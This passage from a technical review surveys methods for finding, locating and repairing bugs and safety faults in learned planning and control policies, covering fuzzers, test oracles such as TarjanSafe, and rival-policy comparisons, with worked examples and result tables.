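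| Domain (test problems) | Solved: original rule | Solved: most validation problems | Solved: test score | Solved: best version | Bugs: most validation problems | Bugs: test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (60) | 39.3 | 50.3 | 50.3 | 52.5 | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| Childsnack (60) | 14.5 | 35.8 | 35.8 | 43.3 | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Ferry (63) | 38.5 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Floortile (60) | 17.5 | 21.5 | 23.0 | 25.8 | 3.0% | 3.1% |
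| Miconic (70) | 48.8 | 66.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 66.7% | 47.5% |
| Rovers (39) | 8.5 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 15.0 | 39.8% | 39.8% |
| Satellite (60) | 53.3 | 56.3 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 39.4% | 34.4% |
| Sokoban (43) | 4.5 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 34.6% | 33.9% |
| Spanner (84) | 6.0 | 81.8 | 73.0 | 82.3 | 49.5% | 43.8% |
| Transport (55) | 37.0 | 38.8 | 41.0 | 42.3 | 30.3% | 21.4% |

Across all ten domains, the policies chosen by the original rule solved about 268 of the 594 test problems. Choosing the version that solved the most validation problems raised the total to 432, and choosing by the full test score raised it to 434. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from using validation problems, which requires no bug-finding.

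Bug-finding made more difference to the quality of the plans. It reduced the share of bugs by about 19 percentage points in Miconic, 9 in Transport, 6 in Spanner and 5 in Satellite, though the chosen Spanner policies also solved fewer problems. In the other six domains, the share changed by less than a point. Eisenhut and colleagues found that the second and third parts of the score mostly broke ties, and that giving them more weight led to worse choices. Sievers and colleagues later tested a policy chosen with this score, using other saved versions as test oracles.

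Eisenhut and colleagues also used the score during training to decide which saved version to train further, instead of always continuing from the latest. Without branching, the number of test problems solved rose from about 410 to 412 with a total of 40 rounds, but fell from about 434 to 427 with 240 rounds. They partly expected this, because concentrating on a few promising versions makes more sense when there is little time to try others. They also warn that repeatedly choosing versions using the same validation problems can favour policies that suit those problems in particular.

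### Starting training runs from bugs

Eniser and colleagues used bugs as training material in 2025. They had a quick oracle, which compares the policy's rewards from an easier state and a harder one, and they ran it at intervals during training:

1. Before training, the fuzzer generates a fixed pool of pairs of states.
2. After every 2% of training, the oracle tests the current policy on the whole pool and adds any bugs to a collection. A state that fails several tests goes in several times, which raises its chance of selection.
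3. Each training run starts from a state in the collection with probability *p*\*, and otherwise from a normal start.

If *p*\* is too high, the policy may get worse from normal starts. The training program therefore adjusts it according to how steady recent rewards have been:

$$p^{*} = \alpha(1 - \Delta)$$

Here Δ is the average size of the change in reward from one run to the next, after dividing every reward by the largest. The constant α, usually 0.5, sets the maximum value of *p*\*. If recent rewards were 80, 100, 90 and 100, the changes are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so *p*\* is about 0.43. If they were 100, 20, 90 and 10, *p*\* falls to about 0.12. The formula measures only how steady the rewards are, so a policy that does equally badly on every run also gets a high *p*\*.

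Eniser and colleagues trained policies with and without this method in six environments, five times each. A policy with a higher reward may have fewer bugs anyway, so they compared policies with similar rewards:

| Environment | Effect on the number of bugs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Fewer at every reward level | Clearly positive |
| Highway | Substantially fewer across reward levels | Clearly positive |
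| Dynamic Obstacle | Slightly fewer at every reward level | Mildly positive |
| Go To Object | Fewer at the two highest reward levels, mixed below | Mildly positive |
| Intersection | Fewer at some reward levels, more at one | Mixed |
| Bipedal (two-legged walker) | Fewer for rewards of 230 to 250, otherwise similar | Mixed |

The method also produced high-reward policies somewhat less often, a drawback that comparisons at equal reward don't show. It still produced some policies at the top reward level in every environment.

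Eniser and colleagues suggest several reasons for the uneven results. In hard environments such as Bipedal, training is already unstable, and practice on bug states can make the policy forget how to act from normal starts. It then goes back and forth between the two without improving. Bipedal is also the only one of the six with continuous actions. In Go To Object there were few bugs, so the policy could overfit to them, and the experimenters lowered α to 0.35. They also mention the learning algorithm's settings as a possible factor.

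### Evaluation stages

Eniser and colleagues credit Gros and colleagues with using the idea earlier, in papers from 2023 and 2024 that select start states to make policies safer. Both papers build evaluation stages into training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2024) addresses problems where policies that are both safe and successful are hard to find.

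Scherer (2025) explains in a bachelor's thesis that the 2024 method uses statistical model checking and state restorations to guide exploration. Statistical model checking estimates a probability from many simulated runs and gives the accuracy of the estimate. By a standard bound, 738 independent runs are enough to estimate a policy's chance of reaching the goal to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Restoring a state means returning the simulator to it, so the learner can practise from there without having to reach it again.

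The statistical guarantee is an advantage over Eniser and colleagues' oracle, which only flags suspicious states. But the guarantee holds only for the policy and start states that were evaluated, so it no longer applies once further training changes the policy. Scherer notes that the method had so far been shown to work only in discrete settings.

### When the policy has seen the test

A policy can do better on the test states than on other states even if nobody trains on them. Suppose an engineer has 240 policies, each of which succeeds from 80% of all states, and tests each on 50 states. If the results are independent, the top score will typically be 47 out of 50, or 94%, but the policy that earned it will still succeed from only about 80% of new states. Saved versions of one network tend to behave alike, which makes the effect smaller, but the top score will still tend to be too high.

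Two of the groups guarded against this. Eisenhut and colleagues chose policies on validation problems and reported results on different ones. Rutherford and colleagues faced the reverse problem, because they wanted to know how each policy performed on its worst levels. They ran each policy ten times on each of 10,000 new solvable levels and selected the levels with the lowest success rates. Some levels were selected because of bad luck, so they reran each policy on its selected levels and reported only the second result.

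Training on test states carries a greater risk, because the network may learn what to do in those states without acquiring a general skill. Eniser and colleagues counted bugs in the same pool that supplied the extra start states, and they don't describe a second pool. Their results show that training can remove bugs from the pool, but not how far the improvement extends to other states. Counting bugs in a new pool from the same fuzzer would help show this.

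With their oracle, the number of reported bugs can also fall because the policy got worse. The van in the earlier example takes 12 minutes with a lorry in the way and 15 minutes on the clear street. Retraining might remove the bug by cutting the clear-street time to 10 minutes. But if it instead raised the time with the lorry to 16 minutes and left the clear-street time unchanged, the oracle would stop reporting the bug even though the van had become slower. To tell these cases apart, the engineer has to look at the rewards from both states as well as the number of bugs.

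An engineer with 500 bug states could train on 400 and keep 100 for the final test. A random split isn't enough, because a fuzzer makes new states by slightly changing earlier ones, so near-copies would end up in both sets. It is safer to keep similar states in the same set, or to generate the final test from different problems. If the engineer retrains the policy because it did badly on that test, the next version will need a new test.

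## Separating avoidable from unavoidable failures and locating the faulty decision (2025)

To repair a policy, an engineer needs to know which decision to change. Finding a bug state isn't enough to identify that decision, because the policy may make the mistake at any point in the run that follows. Steinmetz and colleagues left locating the mistake to later work. In 2025, Jain and colleagues solved this problem for safety failures. Their procedure searches for a run that ends in failure, checks from which states on that run the failure was avoidable, and identifies the decision that made it unavoidable.

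### Safety under every possible outcome

In this work, an action can have several possible outcomes, and the model includes these outcomes but not their probabilities. For example, a truck that brakes on ice may or may not slow down. A policy is safe from a state if none of its possible runs from there meets the failure condition. A state is safe if at least one policy is safe from it, and unsafe otherwise. An unsafe state doesn't have to be a failure. In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues give the example of a car that is going too fast to brake, which is already in an unsafe state though it hasn't crashed yet.

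The policy value is 1 if the policy can fail from a state and 0 if it can't:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ meets the failure condition} \\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is a goal state} \\ \max_{s'} V^{\pi}(s') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *s′* ranges over the possible outcomes of the action π(s). The formula takes the maximum over these outcomes, so one bad outcome among fifty gives a value of 1, and this is therefore the worst-case standard. A run that loops forever without failing counts as safe. The formula only requires the values in such a loop to equal one another, so Jain and colleagues take the smallest solution, 0.

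The optimal value V\*(s) is the lowest value that any policy achieves, so it is 0 for a safe state and 1 for an unsafe one. A bug is a state where Vπ(s) = 1 and V\*(s) = 0, such as one where the policy accelerates a car towards a wall when it could have braked. The alternative policy has to avoid failure whichever outcomes occur, so it cannot rely on knowing them in advance.

### From bugs to faults

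If the car turned a corner 27 steps before it accelerated towards the wall, the state at the corner also counts as a bug, even though turning there may have been sensible. Jain and colleagues therefore define a fault as a single decision, taken in a safe state, whose possible outcomes include an unsafe state.

Suppose the delivery van is heading for a wall. At each step, the policy raises the speed by 1, lowers it by 1 or leaves it alone, and the van then moves a number of metres equal to its new speed. If the van is at speed 4 and the policy lowers the speed at every step, the van still travels 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 metres before it stops.

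| Metres to the wall | Speed | Metres needed to stop | State | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0 | Safe, and a bug | Accelerate |
| 14 | 2 | 1 | Safe, and a bug | Accelerate |
| 11 | 3 | 3 | Safe, and a bug | Accelerate |
| 7 | 4 | 6 | Safe, and a bug | Accelerate (the fault) |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | Unsafe, and not a bug | Brake |

The van hits the wall on the next move. Four states are bugs, but only the decision taken 7 metres from the wall is a fault, since braking there would have stopped the van one metre short of the wall. At the last decision before the crash, the van is braking as hard as it can, so an engineer who looked only at that decision would not find the fault.

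When each action has only one possible outcome, a run from a safe state to a failure contains exactly one fault, because no action leads from an unsafe state back to a safe one. When the same action can have different outcomes, a run can contain more than one fault. A van that overtakes on a blind bend commits a fault even if the road turns out to be clear, and it can commit another at the next bend.

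### Finding a run that fails

The fuzzer draws a start state at random and lets the policy choose every action, then picks one of the possible outcomes after each action. Every run it produces could therefore occur when the policy is in use. By contrast, the random actions of the 2022 planning fuzzer could lead to states that the policy would never visit by itself.

The fuzzer steers towards failures by estimating how far each outcome is from meeting the failure condition. If the condition is that a truck's position exceeds 30, a truck at position 26 is 4 away. The fuzzer adds the distances when a condition joins two comparisons with "and", and takes the smaller distance when it joins them with "or".

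The estimate is crude because it ignores speed. A truck parked at position 29 looks closer to failure than one at position 24 that is moving 8 positions per step. Looking ahead corrects some of these errors. One version of the fuzzer compares only the states that could come next. Another keeps looking further ahead until it finds a failure or one state is closer to failure than all others at the same depth.

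Jain and colleagues ran each version 1,000 times on each problem. On all problems where the environment could produce different outcomes and the fuzzer found failures, the guided versions produced more failing runs than choosing each outcome with equal probability. The version with unlimited lookahead had the clearest advantage but took by far the most time.

### How TarjanSafe decides whether a state is safe

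Once the fuzzer has a failing run, the test oracle has to decide whether another policy could have guaranteed safety from a given state on it. The most effective algorithm in the study, TarjanSafe, tries to build such a policy:

1. If the state meets the failure condition, or an earlier check proved it unsafe, answer "unsafe". If it is a goal, or an earlier check proved it safe, answer "safe".
2. Otherwise, pick an action and check each of its possible outcomes in the same way.
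3. If an outcome is a state that the search is still in the middle of checking, the search has found a loop. Let that outcome pass for now.
4. If every outcome passes, the state passes. If any outcome is unsafe, drop the action and try the next one.
5. If no actions are left, record the state as unsafe.

Finding a loop is often the quickest way to prove safety. If the van can circle a block forever without risk, there is no need to check whether it could ever deliver its parcel.

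But a loop can also make the search judge a state safe too early, which is why step 3 lets the outcome pass only "for now". Suppose the van's only action at junction A is to drive on, which can lead either to side street B or onto a collapsed bridge, and the only road from B leads back to A. The search checks B first, finds that it returns to A, and lets it pass. It then reaches the bridge, so A is unsafe, and so is B because it leads only to A. If the program had already recorded B as safe, it would give the wrong answer the next time a run went through B.

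TarjanSafe avoids this with Robert Tarjan's 1972 method for finding groups of states that can all reach one another. It records a state as safe only if the search entered the group at that state and has finished checking everything that depends on it, because then no unfinished check can overturn the result.

### Allowing only a few departures

A tester may also want to know how few decisions per run would have to change to make the policy safe. Jain and colleagues call a state *r*-safe if some safe policy departs from the tested one at most *r* times on any run from that state. If the tested policy can fail from a 1-safe state, overriding at most one decision per run is enough to prevent the failure.

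In the wall example, suppose the tester makes the van brake 7 metres from the wall. If the policy then keeps braking on its own and the van stays stopped, one departure is enough. If the policy accelerates again at every opportunity, the tester has to override it at every step, even after the van has stopped. No finite *r* is large enough for that, although the safe alternative is just to stand still.

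Standard planning algorithms can find the *r*-safe states by assigning a penalty of 1 to each departure from the tested policy and *r* + 1 to a failure. With *r* = 2, the penalty for a failure is 3, so a policy whose total penalty never exceeds 2 avoids failure with at most two departures. TarjanSafe instead tracks how many departures are still allowed and subtracts 1 each time its chosen action differs from the tested policy's.

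### Working backwards along the run

To find the faults, the program checks the states of the failing run in reverse order. The states near the end are close to failure, and the program can reuse the results from them when it checks earlier ones.

The program can confirm a bug by finding one safe policy from the state. Locating a fault takes more proof, because the program must also show that one of the outcomes is unsafe, which means ruling out every alternative policy from that outcome.

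*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) describes an algorithm, ReachECO, that works backwards in a similar way. It keeps a growing "losing set" of regions from which it has proved that nothing the controller is allowed to do can avoid a violation. It then looks for alternative actions that keep the system out of that set.

### Benchmarks and results

The benchmarks include planning puzzles such as Blocksworld and sliding tiles, the Beluga aircraft-parts task, and control tasks such as balancing a pole and following a car. Jain and colleagues also wrote a family of problems in which a truck collects packages along a line. The truck can change its speed by one unit at a time and load packages only when it has stopped. It must not drive off the end of the line, and in some versions its brakes may fail or packages may fall off.

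The tested policies were neural networks. For the control and truck problems, the experimenters trained several networks per problem and kept the best-performing unsafe one. The results therefore measure how well the method analyses unsafe policies, not how common such policies are.

In Blocksworld, no version of the fuzzer found a failing run, which is only weak evidence that those policies are safe.

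For the remaining problems, the oracles checked up to 1,000 states each from the failing runs, with a limit of 30 minutes per state. They decided nearly all of these states in a fraction of a second. TarjanSafe was the fastest at confirming bugs and at showing that failure was unavoidable. LRTDP, an older planning algorithm, was slightly slower overall but did better on the hardest unsafe states. Value iteration, which builds the whole state space before it starts, almost always ran out of memory.

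Limiting the search to one or two departures did not confirm bugs any faster, although it leaves far fewer policies to consider. The unlimited search was fast because it could use loops that contain a departure, which a limited search can't do. The limited searches also missed a considerable share of the bugs. They were nearly always faster at giving a negative answer, but that answer doesn't rule out a bug, because a state that isn't 1-safe may still be safe with two or more departures.

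TarjanSafe located at least one fault in 86% of the failing runs, and almost always exactly one. A failing run that contains a safe state must contain a fault, because the policy's action in the last safe state leads to an unsafe one. In the other 14%, the run may never have visited a safe state, or the analysis may have run out of time or memory. Jain and colleagues don't report how many runs fall into each group.

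The limited searches were more useful here than for confirming bugs. On some runs, the unlimited search took a long time to prove that an outcome was unsafe, while a limited search quickly showed that no single departure from the policy could prevent failure. The limited searches also found several faults on the same run more often. But a fault found this way only means that the policy moved from a state where one or two changes would have been enough to avoid failure to one where they might not be.

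### Why safety can be cheaper to test than cost

To confirm a cost bug, a tester has to find a plan that reaches the goal, often in a task where planning is too slow. In a safety test, the alternative policy doesn't have to reach the goal, so it can wait or drive in circles.

This helps only where waiting and circling are possible. In one of the icy truck problems, the truck can be safe only by reaching its goal. The fault analysis by Cascioli and colleagues ran out of memory on a larger version of that problem. Deciding whether a state is safe remains hard in general.

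TarjanSafe's running time can grow exponentially with the number of states, as Schmalz and Jain (2026) prove in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*. Within a group of connected states, the algorithm records only the entry state as safe, so it may check the others again each time it reaches them by a new route. Schmalz and Jain describe a task in which each added layer doubles the number of routes. With 30 layers, the task has only 62 states but more than a billion routes.

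They also considered working backwards from the failure states to identify other unsafe states, which in theory takes time proportional to the number of transitions. In practice, the method ran out of memory before taking a step backwards, because there were too many failure states to list.

The paper's own algorithm, iPI, avoids both problems. It follows a candidate policy, visits each state at most once per pass, and changes an action only when it finds that the action can lead to an unsafe state. If a pass reaches no unsafe state, the candidate is safe. Every other pass marks at least one more state as unsafe, so the number of passes can't exceed the number of states.

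iPI and TarjanSafe performed about equally well on enlarged versions of the 2025 benchmarks, with up to 80 whole-number variables, and iPI decided almost every state within a second. Schmalz and Jain then added a task based on the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird crosses the screen repeatedly and must never hit an obstacle. TarjanSafe's running time grew exponentially faster than iPI's when a safe policy existed. The running times did not differ significantly when no safe policy existed, because the search could prove the state unsafe without following every route.

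### Repairing the faults

An engineer can use a list of faults to see which decisions to change, but changing one may affect many others. Cascioli and colleagues worked with policies made of about 20 small decision trees. Each tree sorts the state into one of its end points, which gives every action a score, and the policy takes the action with the highest total. To remove a fault, they change the scores as little as needed to give a different action the highest total in the faulty state. They then look for new faults and repeat the process. The replacement action may also be a fault, so the program continues to forbid every faulty decision it has found.

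Because many states share an end point, one change can also correct similar mistakes elsewhere. To measure this effect, the experiments compared the method with patches that each apply to a single faulty state. The table gives the share of start states from which the policy was unsafe and the share of sampled runs that reached the goal.

| Problem | Unsafe: before | Unsafe: single-state patches | Unsafe: changed scores | Reached goal: before | Reached goal: changed scores |
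|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (version CI) | 1.1% | 0% | 0% | 92.0% | 77.7% |
| Blocksworld (version CA) | 1.3% | 0.9% | 0% | 91.8% | 37.3% |
| Beluga (5 jigs) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 69.4% | 100% |
| One-way truck line (large) | 100% | 95.3% | 1.2% | 0% | 98.8% |
| One-way truck line (large, icy, with parking) | 99.9% | 99.7% | 21.1% | 46.2% | 46.2% |
| Two-way truck line (small, icy) | 100% | 99.2% | 0% | 17.2% | 13.8% |
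| Follow Car | 22.4% | 22.4% | 0% | 77.6% | 100% |

In the truck and car problems, the final measurement used different start states from those used to find the faults, so the improvement extends beyond the states the program had worked on. Blocksworld and Beluga had too few start states to keep a separate set.

The repaired policies usually reached the goal at least as often as before, since a run that crashes doesn't reach the goal. The main exception is Blocksworld, where the repaired policy avoided failure but often went round in loops, and in version CA the share of runs that reached the goal fell by more than half. The safety test does not detect this looping, so an engineer who repairs faults also has to check that the policy still reaches the goal.

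### What the test needs and what it leaves out

The fault analysis needs a model that lists every possible outcome of every action. An ordinary driving simulator shows one outcome at a time, and even many runs cannot prove that no others exist. As with any worst-case standard, the result also depends on which outcomes whoever builds the model includes.

The method also assumes that a policy can observe the complete state. If the model's state includes a cyclist hidden behind a parked lorry, the search may find a policy that slows down only when she is there. A van that can't see her couldn't follow that policy, but the test would still classify the failure as avoidable.

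The most important omission in the worst-case standard is probability. If each attempt to brake fails independently with a probability of 0.1, five attempts in a row all fail once in 100,000 times, but the standard treats that sequence the same as a common one. Under this standard, a policy that accepts a tiny risk to save an hour's driving commits a fault if a completely safe alternative exists.

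Ignoring probabilities can also hide bad decisions. Suppose the van is on an icy road where no policy can guarantee safety. The chance of a crash is 1% if it drives slowly and 60% if it drives fast. The state is unsafe either way, so driving fast counts as neither a bug nor a fault.

Cascioli and colleagues argue that every fault needs fixing if the user requires absolute safety and a safe policy exists, as it does in 12 of their 13 benchmark domains. Where some risk is unavoidable or worth taking, they suggest setting an upper limit on the probability of failure. A fault would then be a decision after which no policy can stay within the limit. With a 5% limit, for example, a decision would be a fault if it took the van from a state where the best policy fails 1% of the time to one where the best policy fails 10% of the time. They leave the search for such faults to future work.

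*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) presents a program that checks whether a neural policy's probability of failure stays below a given limit. The program merges similar states into groups and splits a group when merging has made an impossible failure look possible. It produced useful bounds on problems where standard probabilistic model checkers solved almost nothing. To locate faults under such a limit, a tester would also need to know the lowest probability of failure that any policy could achieve from each state.

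## Testing a policy against other learned policies (2022 to 2026)

Comparing two policies requires only a simulator that can start both from the same state, whereas a search like TarjanSafe requires a model that lists every outcome of every action. Before 2022, testers compared a controller with whatever alternative they had, such as an older warning system. More recently, they have created alternatives from material produced during training and testing, including recorded action sequences, saved versions of the network and logs of the tested policy's own runs.

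### Button presses against a trained network

In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Tappler, Cano and colleagues tested networks that play Super Mario Bros., a video game in which Mario runs through a level and loses a life if he falls into a pit or hits an enemy. They compared the networks with a sequence of button presses that finished the level. A program found this sequence by trying one press after another and backing up whenever Mario died.

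The search also shows where the level is dangerous. Tappler and colleagues call a state bad if every policy is certain to fail from it. A boundary state is one that isn't bad but has an action that can lead to a bad state. For example, Mario is in a boundary state if he can still jump over a pit now, but after one more step will fall in whatever he does. The program finds boundary states where it had to backtrack. "Bad" is stricter than Jain and colleagues' "unsafe". An icy road where even the slowest driver crashes 1% of the time is unsafe but not bad.

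If an action can have several outcomes, the program has to repeat it to see them all. To see an outcome of probability *p* with confidence *c*, it needs

$$n = \frac{\log(1-c)}{\log(1-p)}$$

repetitions, which is 22 when *p* is 0.1 and *c* is 90%. That confidence applies to one outcome. If the search depends on seeing a hundred such outcomes, it will almost certainly miss at least one.

To test an agent, the program replays the recorded presses up to a boundary state, then gives the agent control for 40 steps. An agent that could only run and jump to the right lost a life in 10% of these tests, while the agent with the most available moves lost one in about 38%. The recorded presses complete the level from each of these states, so the failures were avoidable, provided the game responds the same way each time. Tests that began slightly before or after a boundary state exposed further failures.

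Another set of tests weakens this guarantee. It replaces the last few button presses before a boundary state with every possible combination of moves, and some combinations may leave Mario in a bad state. The program discards a test if Mario is already dead when the agent takes over, but not if he is still alive and can no longer avoid dying.

To test performance, Tappler and colleagues mutated the successful sequence over 50 generations, favouring versions that reached new places, made progress and finished quickly. They then played the first 20 presses of a randomly chosen sequence and compared the reward from continuing the sequence with the reward from letting the agent take over. They repeated this after 40 presses, 60 and so on, and averaged the rewards at each length.

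Near the start of the first level, only the well-trained agent with the fewest moves earned more than the sequences. In the second level, no agent matched them until very late, when the replayed presses had already carried Mario past several dangers. Finding and mutating the sequences took a few hours on a laptop, while training the agents took days on a computing cluster. But a fixed list of presses can't react to what happens in the game, so it competes well with trained agents only when the game unfolds much the same way every time.

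Averaging also hides individual bugs. Suppose the agent earns 100 points from one state, where the sequence earns 60, and 20 points from another, where the sequence earns 50. The agent leads by 60 to 55 on average, yet it has a gap of at least 30 in the second state. If the sequences lead on average, the agent must have a gap in at least one state, but the average doesn't show which.

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) argues that the safety tests apply only to policies that choose actions at random, and that they may miss safety problems in more complex environments. The first criticism looks mistaken, because a deterministic agent can also take over from a boundary state. The second is fair, because all the boundary states lie along one route through the level, and an agent that takes another route will meet different dangers.

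### Tests that at least one policy can pass

Betten and colleagues keep only test cases that at least one policy in a set has passed, and rank them by difficulty. A case's difficulty score is the share of policies that fail it, or zero if none passes. The cases can come from any source.

With 15 policies, a case scores 0.47 if 8 of them pass it and 0.93 if only one does. It scores 0 if none of them pass it, the same as if all 15 do.

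If one policy passes a case, the case is solvable, because each case fixes the simulator's random draws. But the experiments used a weak sense of "solvable". A policy failed only if its game ended within ten steps, so a policy that was certain to lose on the eleventh step still passed. Because the draws are fixed, this test also uses the replay standard, under which a policy can pass by luck.

A case that no policy passes is much harder to interpret. Betten and colleagues tested their policies on failures that MDPFuzz had found in small versions of four Atari games. In Seaquest, 89% of these cases were passed by at least one policy, compared with only 38% in Space Invaders. They suspect that many of the remaining cases are unsolvable, but all their policies came from the same training script and may share the same weaknesses. In *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems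 Using Differential Testing*, Anand, Mehta and colleagues also distinguish an agent's own errors from "environment errors", where the task itself is unsolvable.

The filter also produces useful tests for other policies. Betten and colleagues ran the selected cases on 20 policies that were not used to select them. The failure rate was 5 to 17 percentage points higher than on cases selected as solvable failures of a single policy. When a new policy fails one of the filtered cases, the tester already knows that another policy passed it.

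The computation needed grows in proportion to the number of policies, while the benefit of adding each one shrinks. The highest possible score is 0.8 with 5 policies, 0.9 with 10 and 0.95 with 20. Choosing only the highest-scoring cases also produces a narrow test suite. In Asterix, one policy accounted for 91% of passes on the 2,500 hardest cases. Betten and colleagues therefore group cases by how confident the policies are and how much their behaviour differs, and keep the hardest case in each group. This raised the number of different situations per test case from about 2 to 31 in Space Invaders, but slightly reduced it in Breakout.

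### Saved versions as rivals

Sievers and colleagues test a policy against other versions of the same network saved during training, which requires no extra training. For each planning policy from Eisenhut and colleagues, they took the 240 saved versions, tested the one with the best test score, and kept 20 highly ranked versions to compare it with.

Running all 20 rivals from every test state would take too long, so the oracle tries at most five. It starts with those that have the highest success rate so far, calculated as the number of bugs exposed divided by the number of runs. Every rival starts with a rate of 1, so untried ones are tried early. If one rival has exposed 4 bugs in 10 runs, another 3 in 6, and a third hasn't run yet, the oracle tries the third, then the second, then the first. It abandons a run once the run's cost reaches the tested policy's cost, and stops once a rival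 beats the tested policy.

Sievers and colleagues keep a large set of rivals partly because a poor policy may be good in some part of the state space. But under this rule, such a policy will seldom be tried in the few states where it would win, because its success rate covers all the states where it has run, and it usually loses.

A rival can also do better than the tested policy on only part of a run. Suppose the delivery van takes 9 minutes to drive from the depot to a bridge and 5 minutes from the bridge to the address. A rival reaches the bridge in 6 minutes, then drives in circles forever. Following the rival's route to the bridge and the van's own route from there would take 11 minutes instead of 14, so the depot is a bug. To find such combinations, the extended oracle keeps the same kind of cost records as the bound-maintenance oracle, but passes improvements back along the runs of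 all the policies. The two oracles can share their records.

### Why a late bug makes every earlier state a bug

The extended oracle also looks for rivals that do better from later states on the tested policy's run. Suppose that *t* is a bug, and that the policy reached it from *s* by an action of cost *c*. Then

$$V^{*}(s) \;\le\; c + V^{*}(t) \;<\; c + V^{\pi}(t) \;=\; V^{\pi}(s)$$

The first step holds because one way to act from *s* is to take the policy's own action and then follow the best plan from *t*. The second holds because *t* is a bug, and the last because the policy's cost from *s* is the cost of that action plus the policy's cost from *t*. So *s* is a bug too, and the same argument applies to each earlier state, back to the start.

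The gap at any state in a trip is at least as large as the gap at every later state. If the van wastes 4 minutes after the bridge, every earlier state on that trip has a gap of at least 4 minutes. But a gap before the bridge doesn't imply one after it, since the van may waste time early and then drive perfectly.

The oracle therefore starts at the end of the run and works backwards, trying rivals at each state with a probability of 30%. Rivals' runs from late states are often short, and if a rival does better from one state, the policy is also suboptimal at every earlier state in the run. This inference depends on every action having a single outcome. If the van crosses the bridge on only one trip in a hundred, 4 minutes wasted after the bridge add only 0.04 minutes to the average gap at the depot.

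### Results in ten planning domains

Sievers and colleagues compared their rival policies with the best earlier oracle, which combines state comparisons, a short search and plan improvement. The table shows the share of test states that each confirmed as bugs in seven of the ten domains. It separates states from which the tested policy reached the goal (solved) from those where it did not (unsolved).

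| Domain | Unsolved states: earlier oracle | Unsolved: rivals | Unsolved: combined | Solved states: earlier oracle | Solved: rivals | Solved: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 48.1% | 35.4% | 75.0% | 33.4% | 68.5% | 77.4% |
| Ferry | No such states | No such states | No such states | 7.0% | 16.2% | 17.6% |
| Floortile | 2.6% | 9.3% | 9.6% | 31.6% | 23.3% | 32.4% |
| Miconic | No such states | No such states | No such states | 51.9% | 61.2% | 63.2% |
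| Rovers | 99.4% | 44.1% | 99.2% | 37.5% | 29.3% | 37.7% |
| Sokoban | 73.2% | 6.1% | 73.2% | 28.5% | 5.3% | 28.5% |
| Transport | 98.6% | 95.7% | 99.3% | 36.9% | 47.1% | 56.3% |

Adding rivals helped most in Blocksworld. The combined oracle confirmed far more bugs there than the rivals or the earlier methods did alone, so the two were largely finding different bugs. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place, adding rivals didn't change either figure.

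The saved versions also solve different problems in some domains. When Sievers and colleagues ran ten versions in turn on each problem and kept the best plan, the number of solved problems rose from 42 to 53 in Childsnack and from 22 to 33 in Floortile. In Sokoban it rose only from 7 to 8, which helps explain why testing against other policies found so few bugs there.

### Training a challenger on the policy's own runs

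A tester who buys a finished policy may have no saved versions of it, and training a new rival from nothing can take weeks. Delta, the tool that He and colleagues built, instead makes a rival out of test logs:

1. Search for crashes with the fuzzer CureFuzz for two hours, and record every state, action and reward along the way.
2. Train a second policy, the challenger, on these recordings without any further use of the simulator. This is called offline reinforcement learning.
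3. Spend another two hours looking for start states from which the challenger collects more total reward than the tested policy. Each one counts as an "optimality issue".

He et al. tried three ways to train the challenger. Behavioural cloning imitates the recorded actions. BCQ looks for better actions but stays close to those in the recordings, and CQL assigns lower values to actions that the recordings rarely contain. BCQ exposed the most issues in all five environments, so they made it the default.

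He and colleagues say that a policy trained offline on another policy's runs can outperform it by combining the good parts of different runs. In their main experiments, the runs can't be joined at a shared state to get a better result, because they assume that the tested policy and the simulator are deterministic, so two runs that pass through the same state continue identically. The challenger has to learn from similar states instead. If the van turns left at one junction and right at a nearly identical one, and turning right works better, the challenger may learn to turn right at both.

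A challenger can be useful even if it scores lower on average than the tested policy. In Acrobot, where the policy swings a jointed arm up to a target height, the BCQ challengers averaged −84.2 points and the tested policy averaged −81.3. The search found about 5,450 start states per session from which the challenger did better.

The search picks start states to mutate according to three measures: how unfamiliar the tested policy's run is, how little the two policies' runs overlap, and the challenger's lead, which enters as

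$$A = e^{R_{\text{challenger}} - R_{\text{tested}}}$$

A tie gives 1, a lead of 2 points gives about 7, and a lead of 10 gives about 22,000. A start from which both policies do equally badly scores the same as any other tie, so the search doesn't favor hopeless situations. In environments where a run earns thousands of points, the formula can produce numbers too large for ordinary computer arithmetic, so the program presumably rescales or caps them. Without this measure, the search found 59% fewer issues in Acrobot.

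He and colleagues found no existing tool with quite the same purpose as theirs, so they used three crash-search methods as baselines: CureFuzz, MDPFuzz and GMT, which generates start states with a diffusion model. Each used the same BCQ challenger as its oracle and had the same two-hour limit.

| Environment | Issues found by Delta | Best baseline | Issues found by that baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
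| CartPole (balance a pole) | 105.6 | CureFuzz | 72.0 | +46.7% |
| MountainCar (drive a weak car uphill) | 3,752.0 | CureFuzz | 1,959.2 | +91.5% |
| Acrobot | 5,450.0 | MDPFuzz | 3,869.0 | +40.9% |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 1,738.8 | GMT | 1,261.2 | +37.9% |
| Walker2D (two-legged robot) | 1,543.2 | GMT | 1,150.4 | +34.1% |

Delta found an average of 2,518 issues per environment and beat the best baseline by an average of 50.2%. Since every method used the same challenger, the 50.2% measures how well Delta chooses start states. It doesn't compare the challenger with other kinds of oracle, such as saved versions or easier situations. The baselines were designed to find crashes, so it isn't surprising that a search that rewards the challenger's lead over the tested policy was better at finding such leads.

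### What a win proves

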